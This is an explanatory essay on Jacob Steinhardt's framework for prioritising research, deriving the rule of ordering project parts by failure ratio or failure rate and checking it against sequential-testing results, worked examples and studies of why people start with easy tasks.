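# Research as a stochastic decision process: how to prioritise uncertain research ideas

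## The problem and Steinhardt's framework

Research prioritisation is the problem of deciding what to work on next when nobody knows which ideas will succeed or how long each will take. It comes up within a single project, when choosing between projects, and when a team divides its work. Statisticians and economists have long studied versions of it under names such as optimal stopping and search theory. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a stochastic decision process*, posted on his homepage on 28 December 2018, is a short treatment for working researchers.

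Steinhardt begins by describing how he used to do the easy parts of a project first and work up to the hard one. (A *project* is a piece of research with a goal that one can reach or miss, and a *part* is a component that must succeed for the project to succeed.) Often the hard part turned out to hide a fundamental obstacle, and he had to scrap the whole plan. For instance, he might spend a while making sure that an algorithm had the right statistical consistency properties (roughly, that its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate), then realise that the algorithm was too inflexible for realistic use. Most of the early work was lost because he could not simply swap in a different hard part; the easy parts only made sense within a structure that he now had to rethink.

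Steinhardt considers that order psychologically attractive because people begin with what they know how to do, which makes a good warm-up. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a tutorial for laboratory scientists, contains a similar observation, that scientists drift towards the easiest experiments. A commenter under *[Link] Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, a post that shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested another reason, that even smart people avoid, mostly without noticing, the part of a project that would show them they are doing the wrong thing.

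Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, a retelling of the essay for business readers, acknowledges that starting with easy tasks helps prevent procrastination and that some of that work remains useful when the plan changes. A bad order therefore wastes only the early work that the next plan cannot use, which in Steinhardt's own cases was most of it.

Steinhardt was a graduate student at Stanford when he wrote the essay, according to Commoncog. According to SCAI's conference biography, *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), he earned a doctorate in computer science under Percy Liang, worked at OpenAI, and became a professor at Berkeley and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. The essay's examples come mainly from machine learning and mathematics. He believes the principles also hold in other fields, but he doesn't argue for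 this.

### Research as a series of decisions

In a *stochastic decision process*, a person repeatedly chooses an action and uses what they learn from it to make the next choice. Each action takes time, perhaps an uncertain amount, and the information it provides is also uncertain ("stochastic" means subject to chance). For a researcher, an action might be coding a prototype or looking for a counterexample to a claim they hope to prove.

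On this view, a plan has to set out both the tasks and what to do after each possible result, including results that end the project. A day that produces a convincing reason to abandon the plan is useful, because it saves all the later days that would have gone into it.

Steinhardt describes this informally. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), a paper about AI systems that carry out research, expresses a version of it in symbols. The state of the research at time t, written S_t, has eight components: question, hypotheses, method, experiments, evidence, claims, resources and history. A language model predicts a decision from the state, a separate component carries it out, and the resulting evidence updates S_t to S_(t+1). A human researcher needs much the same record, because the next choice depends on how much time remains and what has already failed, which an ordinary to-do list doesn't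 show.

Both versions take the list of actions as given, which is a weakness because a rule for ranking actions can't help with an action missing from the list. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* says in its closing remarks that the biggest difficulty lies in the decisions that scientists never think of as decisions. For example, scientists can carefully tune the settings of their next experiment without ever considering whether to let a robot run a hundred experiments over several hours or to spend a day switching to a new catalyst.

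The two goals of the process are a high chance of eventual success and a low expected time (the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances). These goals conflict, because giving up at once takes no time but never giving up gives the best chance of success. There is therefore no single best plan until somebody decides how much time a success is worth. One way to settle this is to attach a penalty to failure, as does *Adjustable Coins*, a computer science paper on choosing among several algorithms for one problem. The best plan is then the one with the lowest expected cost, including the penalty.

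The better choice can depend on how bad it is to fail. In an invented example, plan A succeeds with probability 0.6 and takes 30 days on average, while plan B succeeds with probability 0.4 and takes 20. If failing is as bad as losing 40 days, the expected time plus penalty is 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 days for A and 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 44 for B, so B is slightly better. If failing is as bad as losing 100 days, the totals are 70 for A and 80 for B, so A is better. A doctoral student who needs one result to graduate and a senior researcher with ten other ideas could therefore agree on every probability and still be right to choose differently.

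A deadline makes the conflict worse. In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) model an agent with limited time who divides effort between a risky first idea and a search for alternatives. Finding an alternative is progress, but the agent must still turn it into a solution, and the chance of doing so in time shrinks as the deadline approaches. To finish fast, the agent delays the search for alternatives, which lowers the overall chance of success.

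Steinhardt finds that researchers are often in one of two modes. In "de-risking mode" they try to find out as quickly as possible whether the problem is infeasible. In "execution mode" they assume that it is feasible and try to solve it quickly. A task can suit one mode but not the other. For example, parsing a whole dataset is sensible in execution mode, but it is a slow way to learn whether the data are any good, since looking at a few thousand examples may be enough. He advises doing as much de-risking as is feasible before any execution.

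Steinhardt sums up the principle as "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". Taken literally, this is too broad, because a researcher could learn a great deal from an experiment without helping the project if they would take the same next step whatever the result. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* adds the condition that what researchers learn from an experiment should improve their later choice of a final design. Steinhardt's examples all meet this condition, since a fatal result in any of them would end the plan.

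Steinhardt mentions two complications but mostly leaves them alone. One is building tools, such as scripts that speed up later work. A tool built early saves more time, but one built later is better because the researcher knows what it should do. The other is that research goals are often vague. A researcher may be asking how interesting a problem they can feasibly solve in an area, rather than whether a given problem is solvable. Steinhardt doubts that this changes the principles much, but it does make "success" harder to define and its probability harder to estimate.

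### The probability that the framework needs

A project's success probability is a *degree of belief*, since research projects mostly happen once and the probability can't simply be calculated from past trials. A researcher who puts it at 0.8 is as willing to bet on success as on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. A friend of Commoncog's author asked how anyone could know that such numbers weren't made up. The author replied that people already make these judgments whenever they choose between two activities, and may as well make them within a thoughtful framework. That is a fair reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

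All the numbers below are invented. An *expected value* is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a part that takes 10 days with probability 0.7 and 30 days with probability 0.3 has an expected duration of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 days, even though it will never take 16 days.

The *conditional probability* P(A | B) is the chance of A given that B is true, and it equals P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose a method works on a small dataset with probability 0.5, and on both the small dataset and the full one with probability 0.3. If it works on the small dataset, the probability that it also works on the full one is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

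*Bayes' rule* turns a conditional probability around. Researchers can often judge how likely a test result would be if the project were feasible. What they want is the reverse, the chance that the project is feasible given the result:

P(feasible | result) = P(result | feasible) × P(feasible) / P(result)

Suppose a project has an even chance of being feasible. A feasible project would pass a quick test with probability 0.9, and an infeasible one would pass with probability 0.3. The chance of a pass is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so a pass raises the chance of feasibility to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. A failure lowers it to 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125. A failure changes the estimate more than a pass does because few feasible projects would fail the test.

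The average of the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original 0.5 (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5). This holds for any test, so a researcher who expects a test to raise their confidence on average has set the starting probability too low.

### When every part must succeed, and when one idea is enough

Steinhardt's rules for ordering work concern projects whose parts must all succeed, such as a proof that rests on several intermediate results or an applied system that must be both fast and accurate. In many other research problems, several ideas might work and only one needs to. For example, a single proof is enough to show that a theorem is true. *Adjustable Coins* studies a problem of this kind. Each algorithm has its own cost and chance of success, and the user runs one at a time until something works or it is better to give up and accept the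 penalty.

If a project's parts are independent (the success of one doesn't change the chances of the others), the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their success probabilities. Five parts at 0.8 each give 0.8^5, or about 0.33. With rival ideas, the effort fails only if every idea fails, so five independent ideas at 0.2 each give a success probability of 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67. With these invented numbers, the problem with five unpromising ideas is twice as likely to be solved as the project with five promising parts is to succeed.

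The best order also reverses. For example, two pieces of work might need 5 days each and have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 (again invented), with the result known only at the end.

| | Likely one first | Unlikely one first |
|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 days | 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5 days |
| Either is enough | 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5 days | 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5 days |

"Do the riskiest thing first" is good advice for a project whose parts must all succeed, because the first failure ends the work and the researcher should look for it early. The advice is wrong for rival ideas for solving one problem, where the first success ends the work. The researcher should then start with the most promising idea, at least when the ideas take equally long and would be equally good solutions.

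Real projects nest the two structures. Steinhardt concedes in a footnote that one of his own examples, a project that needs a dataset and then a model, does not quite fit his scheme, because a researcher who finds the first dataset unsuitable can try another. The project needs a dataset, but any suitable one will do. The researcher might reject four before concluding that no suitable one exists and that the project cannot succeed. To apply a rule properly, the researcher has to ask at each level whether a failure would make the level above fail too or only remove one option.

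Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If five rival ideas all depend on the same doubtful premise, they may succeed or fail together, and then the chance that at least one works is 0.2 rather than 0.67. Steinhardt once spent months on approaches that were all failing for the same reason. When every part must succeed, the same dependence raises the chance of success. Five parts that each have a 0.8 chance, and that succeed or fail together, have a 0.8 chance of all succeeding.

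### The claims about productivity, and the reception

Steinhardt says he made little research progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average. He expects the ideas to "at least double" the productivity of readers who do not already work in a similar way. He suggests that one component alone, sorting the parts of a project by how fast they are likely to reveal failure, improves efficiency by a factor of 2 to 3.

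This is one person's report about himself, and he says that other changes contributed. It is weaker evidence still because doctoral students tend to get faster with experience, and people tend to change their methods after an unusually bad stretch, when some recovery was likely anyway. He also does not say what counted as a completed project.

The factor of 2 to 3 can at least be checked by arithmetic. In the table above, with both parts required, the better order cuts the expected time from 9.5 days to 6.5, a factor of about 1.5. The gain is larger for a project with five parts of 5 days each, four with a success probability of 0.95 and one with 0.3 (invented numbers, like the others). Leaving the doubtful part until last takes 22.6 days on average and starting with it takes 10.6, a factor of 2.1. The order does not affect the chance of success, so the time spent per successful project falls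 by the same factor. If all five parts were equally long and equally risky, order would make no difference. A doubling is therefore possible for long projects with one doubtful part, if the researcher used to leave that part until last. The younger Steinhardt fits this description rather well, but there is no reason to suppose that all researchers do.

The essay's readers have largely been people who work on AI safety. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, a guide by a doctoral student, repeats the ordering advice, both of Steinhardt's ways of measuring it, and the two goals. The student explains that most of the guide is selected from other people's advice, so its agreement adds little independent support. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) recommends the principle to people who run experiments on language models. Perez argues that a single message to a chatbot can sometimes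 answer a question that would otherwise require a large training run. Carefully choosing the quickest test can, in Perez's view, yield ten or more times as much information per unit of time, though that figure too is an experienced researcher's impression.

One commenter on Perez's post disagreed, preferring the computer scientist Michael Bernstein's advice to maximise "velocity", the number of ideas tried per unit of time. The commenter argued that in deep learning it is hard, perhaps impossible, to show that an abstract idea cannot work, and that researchers learn little about the next idea when one fails. If that is right, early failure loses much of its benefit, since Steinhardt counts on failures to rule out whole families of attempts.

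Commoncog's author immediately applied the methods to his own projects, but he withdrew the article in an October 2023 update. He had come to think that ideas from investing often do not carry over to career decisions, because capital has more leverage than time. This is a reason not to treat hours as a portfolio of bets, which was the theme of his series, but it does not affect the narrower question of which part of a project to do first.

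## In what order to do the parts of a project

A high chance of failure is a reason to do a part early, since its failure would waste the work already done, while a long duration is a reason to leave it until late, since another part may fail first and make it unnecessary. How hard a part feels is a poor guide to when to do it, because the feeling mixes these two factors.

Doing the easiest part first is right when "easy" only means "quick". Steinhardt gives the example of a project whose parts each have about an 80% chance of success but take different amounts of time. The quickest should go first and the slowest last, because a failure early on can make the later parts unnecessary. He adds that success probabilities are rarely so equal. The parts that feel easy are usually the ones the researcher is sure will succeed, so finishing them reveals little about whether the project will work.

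Doing the hardest part first can go wrong too. Steinhardt compares a long, tricky but familiar calculation with a quicker, unfamiliar task. The unfamiliar task should go first, even though many people would call the calculation harder, because several days of calculating would be wasted if the unfamiliar task then failed. Steinhardt thinks this usually holds even if the calculation is more likely to fail. As an invented example, suppose the calculation takes 5 days and succeeds with probability 0.6, while the unfamiliar task takes 1 day and succeeds with probability 0.8. Starting with the calculation takes 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.6 days on average, and starting with the unfamiliar task takes 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 days.

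### When a failure shows only at the end of a part

Suppose that a project has two parts, that the researcher learns whether a part has failed only on finishing it, and that one failure ends the project. Part 1 takes time t1 and succeeds with probability p1, and likewise for part 2. A researcher who starts with part 1 always spends t1, but goes on to part 2 only if part 1 succeeds. The expected time is therefore t1 + p1 × t2. In the opposite order it is t2 + p2 × t1. Part 1 should go first if

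t1 + p1 × t2 < t2 + p2 × t1

Collecting the terms in t1 on the left and those in t2 on the right gives

t1 × (1 − p2) < t2 × (1 − p1)

and dividing both sides by t1 × t2 gives

(1 − p1)/t1 > (1 − p2)/t2

Each side is the *failure ratio* of one part, which is the chance that it fails divided by the time it takes. The part with the higher failure ratio should go first. If the parts are equally risky, the quicker one should go first, and if they take equally long, the riskier one should.

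Steinhardt makes the same comparison by working out how much time a failure would save. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.9, and a hard task takes 240 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.4. All his numbers are made up. If the easy task goes first, it has a 0.1 chance of failing and saving the 240 minutes of the hard one, which saves 24 minutes on average. If the hard task goes first, it has a 0.6 chance of failing and saving 30 minutes, which saves 18 on average. Both tasks together take 270 minutes, so the expected time is 246 minutes with the easy task first and 252 with the hard task first.

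The failure ratios also favour doing the easy task first, at 0.1/30 = 0.0033 per minute for the easy task and 0.6/240 = 0.0025 for the hard one. The choice is close, though. Steinhardt points out that the hard task should go first if it takes only two hours, or if the easy task has a 95% chance of success.

He then rejects this method for longer projects, because K parts can go in K! different orders (K × (K − 1) × ... × 1), which is 3,628,800 for ten parts. But nobody has to compare them all, because sorting the parts by failure ratio always finds the best order.

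To see why, take any order of the parts and look at two neighbours, i followed by j. Let P be the chance that every part before them succeeds. These two contribute P × (t_i + p_i × t_j) to the expected time, and swapping them changes this to P × (t_j + p_j × t_i). The swap doesn't change the expected time spent on the other parts, because the earlier parts still come first and the researcher reaches the later parts only if both i and j succeed, in either order. So the comparison is the same as in a two-part project, and the swap reduces the expected time exactly when j has the higher failure ratio. Repeating such swaps sorts the parts from the highest failure ratio to the lowest without ever increasing the expected time. This works from any starting order, so no order can beat the sorted one.

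The result is much older than Steinhardt's essay. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who each worked in a different context. The paper is about *sequential testing*, which is the study of how to find out cheaply whether a machine works, a patient is healthy or a product is safe when a single failed test is enough to show that the answer is no. Researchers in that field usually divide each test's cost by its chance of failure and put the test with the lowest ratio first, which gives the same order.

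Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, a review of the field, explains that in general the best plan may choose each test based on earlier results. When all parts of a project must succeed, a fixed order is enough, because work continues only while every part so far has succeeded. Finding the best order by sorting requires the parts to be independent. If the outcome of one part can change the others' chances of success in arbitrary ways, finding the best order is *NP-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

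### When a failure can show at any moment

When a part cannot work, the researcher often discovers this long before finishing it. Steinhardt's other method assumes that the chance of discovering a failure in the next minute stays the same throughout the work. For example, a 30-minute task with a 15% chance of failing has about a 0.54% chance of failing in each minute, since 0.9946^30 is about 0.85. A part would behave like this if it consisted of many small steps, each equally likely to expose a fatal problem. A long proof might come close, but an experiment that yields one number at the end would not.

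The *failure rate*, written λ (lambda), is this chance per unit of time. The probability that no failure has appeared after time s is e^(−λs). When the researcher finishes the part, at time t, this must equal the success probability p, so

λ = −ln(p)/t

Steinhardt recommends doing the parts in descending order of λ, the failure rate, so that failures tend to come early. Under the rule's assumption, this order minimises the expected time spent on the project, for any number of parts. At any moment, the chance that the project has not yet failed is e^(−H), where H is the sum of each part's failure rate multiplied by the time spent on it so far. Doing the parts with the highest failure rates first makes H as large as possible at every moment, so the chance of still being at work is as small as possible. The expected time is that chance added up over all moments, so it is also as small as possible.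 Switching back and forth between unfinished parts cannot reduce it further.

The expected time spent on a single part is (1 − p)/λ, which is less than t because some failures cut the work short. In the earlier example, the failure rate is 0.00351 per minute for the easy 30-minute task and 0.00382 for the hard 240-minute task, so their expected times are 28.47 and 157.16 minutes. Doing the easy task first takes 28.47 + 0.9 × 157.16, or about 169.9 minutes, and doing the hard task first takes 157.16 + 0.4 × 28.47, or about 168.5. It is now slightly better to do the hard task first. Steinhardt attributes this reversal to the assumption about when failures appear, and says both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice.

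The two rules are the same rule under different assumptions about time. If t1 and t2 in the derivation for two parts stand for the time the researcher expects to spend on each part, allowing for an early stop, the part to do first is the one with the highest chance of failure per unit of expected time. If failures show only at the end, the expected time is t, and this chance per unit of time is the failure ratio. If the failure rate is constant, the expected time is (1 − p)/λ, and the chance per unit of time is λ.

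This version also works for cases in between. Suppose the easy task can fail only at its end. The hard task should then go first if its failures show up before the 140th minute on average. Its expected time is then below 0.4 × 240 + 0.6 × 140 = 180 minutes, so its probability of failure divided by its expected time is above 0.6/180, which equals the easy task's 0.1/30.

Researchers seldom need to be so precise. In Steinhardt's example, the wrong order wastes 6 minutes out of about 250 under one assumption and less than a minute and a half out of about 170 under the other. More generally, if two parts each have at least an even chance of success, ordering them by the wrong one of the two rules adds at most about 4% to the expected time.

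When a part will probably fail, it is especially important to consider when the failure would become visible. Suppose one part takes 3.3 days and has a 0.1 chance of success, and another takes 1 day and has a 0.5 chance (invented numbers). The longer part has a slightly higher failure rate, at 0.698 per day against 0.693. But if failures show only at the end of a part, starting with the longer one takes 3.4 days on average, compared with 2.65 days if the shorter one goes first.

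In Steinhardt's other worked example, task A takes 12 hours and succeeds with probability 0.9, and task B takes 2 hours and succeeds with probability 0.65. If failures show only at the end of a task, doing B first takes 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours on average, and doing A first takes 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8. With constant failure rates, the averages are about 9.0 and 12.9 hours. B is quicker and more likely to fail, so it should go first under either rule. If failures show only at the end, B should go first even if A is certain to fail, because A's failure ratio would be only 1/12, or 0.083 per hour, against 0.175 for B. With constant failure rates, A should go first if its chance of success is below about 0.075.

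### How much the right order saves

Suppose a machine learning project has three parts: a measure of some behaviour, a training method that changes the behaviour, and a data set. The numbers are again invented, and the researcher only learns whether a part has failed at the end of that part. The measure takes 2 days and succeeds with probability 0.7, so its failure ratio is 0.15 per day. The training method takes 5 days and succeeds with probability 0.5, so its ratio is 0.10. The data set takes 10 days and succeeds with probability 0.8, so its ratio is 0.02. We assume for now that the researcher can do the parts in any order.

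| Order | Expected days |
|---|---|
| Measure, training, data set | 2 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.35 × 10 = 9.0 |
| Training, measure, data set | 5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.35 × 10 = 9.5 |
| Training, data set, measure | 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.8 |
| Measure, data set, training | 2 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.56 × 5 = 11.8 |
| Data set, measure, training | 10 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.56 × 5 = 14.4 |
| Data set, training, measure | 10 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 14.8 |

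Starting with the part most likely to succeed and ending with the least likely takes 14.4 days on average, nearly the worst result. The reverse order takes 9.5 days, only half a day more than the best order. Most of the saving comes from building the data set only after the other two parts have worked.

The worst order takes 1.64 times as long as the best. A random order takes 11.7 days on average, 1.3 times as long as the best. These gains are worthwhile but smaller than the factor of 2 to 3 that Steinhardt expects from sorting. In his own two examples, the factors are 1.02 and 1.4 when failures show only at the end.

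Agnetis and colleagues prove a limit on how much time the choice of order can save. Any order's expected time is at most the best order's expected time divided by the chance that all the parts succeed. If all the parts succeed, the researcher has to do every one of them, whatever the order. Even the best order's expected time is therefore at least the total time multiplied by that chance, and no order can take longer than the total time.

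The three-part project has a 0.28 chance of complete success, so the worst order could take at most about 3.6 times as long as the best. Ordering can save little time on projects that are likely to succeed, because the best order can take half as long as the worst only if the chance of success is at most one half, and a third as long only if it is at most one third.

The gain comes close to this limit when the doubtful part is quick and the rest of the work is long and safe. Suppose one part takes 1 day and has a 0.3 chance of success, while the others take 20 days and are certain to succeed. Doing the doubtful part last takes 21 days and doing it first takes 7 on average, a factor of 3. This gain is at the upper end of Steinhardt's range, but he gives no calculation or records showing that gains of this size are typical.

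### Parts that have to wait for others

The researcher in the three-part project may be unable to train anything until the data set exists. That rules out three of the six orders. The best remaining order is measure, data set, training, which takes 11.8 days on average, 2.8 days longer than the best order without the constraint. It's therefore worth looking for a way around the constraint, such as training on somebody else's data or on a small part of the data set.

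When one part must come before another, always choosing the available part with the highest failure ratio can be a mistake. As an invented example, suppose that a risky experiment takes 1 day and succeeds with probability 0.3, but first needs 1 day of setup that is certain to succeed. The project also needs a separate 2-day analysis that succeeds with probability 0.8. The researcher can start with either the setup, which has a failure ratio of 0, or the analysis, which has a ratio of 0.1. Starting with the analysis gives an expected time of 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 days. Doing the setup and the experiment first reduces the expected time to 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 days.

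The setup should be judged together with the experiment that depends on it. The two take 2 days and fail with probability 0.7, a ratio of 0.35 per day, which is well above the ratio for the analysis. A safe, tedious task can therefore be worth doing first because an informative one depends on it.

According to Agnetis and colleagues, mathematicians have extended the sorting rule to *series-parallel* constraints, which you can build by repeatedly putting groups of tasks one after another or side by side. Fast methods exist for these, but for constraints of arbitrary shape the problem is *NP-hard*, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. This need not matter much to a single researcher, because a project with eight parts has at most 40,320 possible orders and a computer can check them all.

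### Tests that can run together

Agnetis and colleagues show that if each test has its own cost and tests share no expenses, a deadline is the only reason to run several at once. Running two tests together means paying for both, even though the first might have failed and made the second unnecessary.

Shared setup changes this. Ünlüyurt describes a version of the problem, introduced by Daldal and colleagues in 2016, in which every batch of tests has a fixed cost on top of the cost of each test. Suppose that each batch costs s days to set up, for instance to prepare a set of annotators, and that two tests take t1 and t2 days. Running them separately takes s + t1 + p1 × (s + t2) days on average, and running them together takes s + t1 + t2. Running them together is better if

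p1 × s > (1 − p1) × t2

The left side is the expected time spent on a second setup, and the right side is the expected time wasted on an unnecessary test. If each test takes a day and passes with probability 0.8 (invented numbers), running both at once saves time on average when a setup takes more than a quarter of a day.

The cost in these models is money or effort, which can differ from elapsed time. Two overnight training runs need little of the researcher's attention, and doing them in parallel may give the answer a day sooner. A researcher with spare computing power and little time should therefore run more tests in parallel than is optimal in these models.

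Simple sorting also stops working when there is a deadline. Agnetis and colleagues give an example with three tests and two rounds, with room for two tests in each round. With one choice of their numbers, a cheap test costs 1 and passes with probability 0.1, a free test passes with probability 0.9, and an expensive test costs 10 and passes with probability 0.9. Always picking the batch with the lowest cost per chance of failure means running the free test alone in the first round. The other two tests must then run together in the second round, at an expected cost of 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. Running the cheap test first and the other two afterwards has an expected cost of only 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

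### "Monkey first"

A popular version of the ordering advice comes from Astro Teller, who runs X, the lab Google founded for ambitious technology projects. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. The team should spend "zero time thinking about the pedestal" at the start, since anybody can build one and it will be worthless if the monkey can't learn. Teller expects some people to build the pedestal first anyway, so they have something to show when the boss asks for a status update.

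If the pedestal is certain to succeed, its failure ratio is zero and it should come last, as Teller advises. But a quick part with a small chance of failing can be worth doing before the hard one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monkey takes 200 days to train and learns with probability 0.1, a failure ratio of 0.0045 per day. If the pedestal takes 1 day and has a 0.02 chance of being impossible, its failure ratio is 0.02 per day and it should go first. The expected time is then 197 days, against 200.1 with the monkey first. Steinhardt's 30-minute task is a more realistic example, at least if failures show only at the end of a part.

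The saving here is only 3.1 days, and it disappears if the pedestal takes more than about four and a half days. Following Teller's rule therefore does little harm in practice, even where the rule is wrong. Doing one quick part first also does little harm, since it can never waste more time than that part takes. The greater danger is that a quick part grows, or that a researcher does many of them in a row. Teller's pedestal builders, for example, spend their time on "authentic Elizabethan-era carving techniques", which would take much more than a day.

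Teller's real example is Foghorn, a project at X to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. He says that making the fuel was relatively straightforward, and that the hardest and most urgent problem was whether its price could compete. X would stop investing unless the team could show that this was possible within five years, and the team eventually chose to end the project. Engineers might easily have left this economic question until the machinery worked. Working out the failure ratios makes this kind of part harder to overlook, as long as the researcher has listed it.

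### Why people start with the easy parts

Good field evidence of a preference for easy work comes from emergency doctors. In the working paper *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 90,000 patient visits over two years at a large city hospital. They reconstructed how busy the department was and which other patients were waiting each time a doctor picked up a new patient. Doctors were more likely to choose easy patients when the department was busy. Choosing easy patients was associated with faster work in the short term, but the doctors who did it more were less productive in the long term.

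The 2020 *Management Science* version of *Task Selection and Workload* extends the data to six years. Choosing easy patients seemed to increase the number of patients a doctor treated in a shift, but after an adjustment for case complexity, it was associated with lower output. Doctors also learned less from easy cases, in that these did less to speed up their later work. The long-term figures don't prove that choosing easy patients slowed doctors down, because those who favour such patients may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

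KC and colleagues suggest three reasons for the habit. People like to feel that they are getting closer to a goal, finishing something feels good, and operations managers learn that taking the shortest job first minimises the average wait. Researchers who do small tasks first may be misapplying that last rule. It suits a queue of patients, because each benefits as soon as their own treatment ends, but in a research project whose parts must all succeed, finishing one part early benefits nobody until the others work too.

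An experiment in the same paper was meant to show which motive is at work, but it deserves little weight. Francesca Gino, one of the four co-authors, was responsible for the experiment's data and analysis. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). Gino denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025).

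Gino's three co-authors on the paper say they never had the experiment's raw data, so they can't check it, though they don't claim it is false. Their statements are on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled which data. They also say that Gino took no part in collecting the hospital data, so the finding that doctors prefer easy patients does not depend on her work.

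Rusou, Amar and Ayal (2020), in *The psychology of task management*, tested whether people choose smaller tasks even when larger ones give a better return for the effort, a habit they call the "smaller tasks trap". According to 1Cademy's *Discussion of Results*, a set of reader's notes on the paper, participants who started with a small task tended to stay with small tasks throughout, which one would not expect if they had planned the first task as a warm-up for larger ones.

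Starting with the hardest parts may build more confidence than starting with easy ones. Habbert and Schroeder's *To build efficacy, eat the frog first*, as quoted in the blog post *To maximize competence and confidence, eat the frog or not*, concludes that people expect to feel more effective if they work up from easy tasks to hard ones, but actually feel more effective when they start with the hardest. The suggested explanation is that people picture the beginning of the sequence more than its end. However, feeling effective isn't the same as working fast, and a theoretically optimal order doesn't help a researcher who can't bring themselves to start on the hard part.

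Putting off difficult work could also lower its quality, according to a study of auditors co-authored by Christian Peters and Bart Dierynck and reported in Wisconsin School of Business' *The Bias That Makes Tough Audit Tasks Even Tougher* (2026). In an audit, as in Habbert and Schroeder's research, the order of tasks matters because it affects the person doing them. Failure ratios leave out this effect, so these studies offer a separate reason to be wary of the habit of doing easy tasks first.

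The reply that easy parts teach something useful is stronger, and a researcher can test it with the same arithmetic. Suppose that an easy part is certain to succeed and takes t_e days, and that doing it first shortens the hard part by x days. The hard part succeeds with probability p_h. Starting with the easy part saves x days, but wastes t_e days if the hard part then fails. The easy part should go first if

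x > (1 − p_h) × t_e

If the easy part takes 3 days and the hard part has a 0.4 chance of success (invented numbers), doing the easy part first is worthwhile only if it saves more than 1.8 days of later work. If the hard part has a 0.9 chance, saving 0.3 days is enough. Doing the easy part first may also teach the researcher something that raises the hard part's chance of success. The reply is therefore most convincing when the project is already likely to work, or when the warm-up is short. An hour of familiar work each morning easily passes this test if it gets the researcher started, but three weeks of it before any attempt at a doubtful part rarely will.

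## Estimating chances and times, and what errors cost

To use the failure ratio, a researcher needs a list of parts, with a success probability and a duration for each. Steinhardt warns that researchers can't estimate these numbers precisely in practice. How much the imprecision matters depends on how large the errors are and how much time is wasted by doing the parts in the wrong order.

### Dividing a project into parts

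A part is worth listing separately if it can fail on its own and the researcher would notice. In the three-part project, the researcher could discover before training anything that the measure doesn't track the behaviour, so the measure is worth listing separately.

Some work can't be divided like this. Steinhardt describes experiments in which three pieces of the setup must all be right before the method works, so he learns nothing until he has fixed several at once. Such pieces are better treated as one part with one probability. He also finds that steps affect each other's difficulty. In a proof, for example, a weak bound in the first step can mean more work in the second.

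When a project is divided into many parts, small errors in their estimated probabilities compound. If five independent parts each have a 0.9 chance of success, the project has a 0.59 chance, but if each part's chance is really 0.8, the project's is only 0.33 (these numbers are invented, as in all the worked examples below). Forgetting a part also makes the estimate too high, because it amounts to giving that part a probability of 1. Researchers can check the product against their own record. If three of their last ten projects succeeded and the new one comes out at 0.6, they have probably missed something, unless they can say why this project is safer.

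### Estimating times

To estimate time, Steinhardt recommends dividing work into much smaller tasks of roughly 20 minutes to 2 hours. A five-day part might contain 30 of them. He predicts how long each will take and records the actual time in a daily log. He says people can improve within a few weeks. When he has been practising, his estimates are off by about 30% on average, with "large tails", meaning a few tasks take far longer than he predicted.

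Errors on separate tasks partly cancel out. If 25 one-hour tasks each have a typical error of 30%, and the errors are unrelated and as often too high as too low, the total will typically be off by about 6% (30% divided by the square root of 25). But one task that runs far over its estimate can outweigh this effect. If 24 of the tasks take an hour each and the last takes 20, the total is 44 hours instead of 25. The most useful figure in the log for planning a whole part is therefore the total actual time divided by the total predicted time.

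That figure will usually be above 1, because people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work overran. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in 1979. In a 1994 study, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days, which was still too short.

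Splitting the work up helps somewhat when estimating time. Kruger and Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer and less biased estimates after listing a task's components. But many delays come from steps that nobody thought to list.

*Reference class forecasting* avoids this problem by starting from how long similar projects took. Kahneman gives the example of a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. When he asked about comparable teams, one member recalled that around 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. This is only one story, and Kahneman tells it because it is striking, but it shows that a few remembered cases can be enough to estimate both numbers in a failure ratio. The hard part for researchers is deciding which past projects are similar enough to count.

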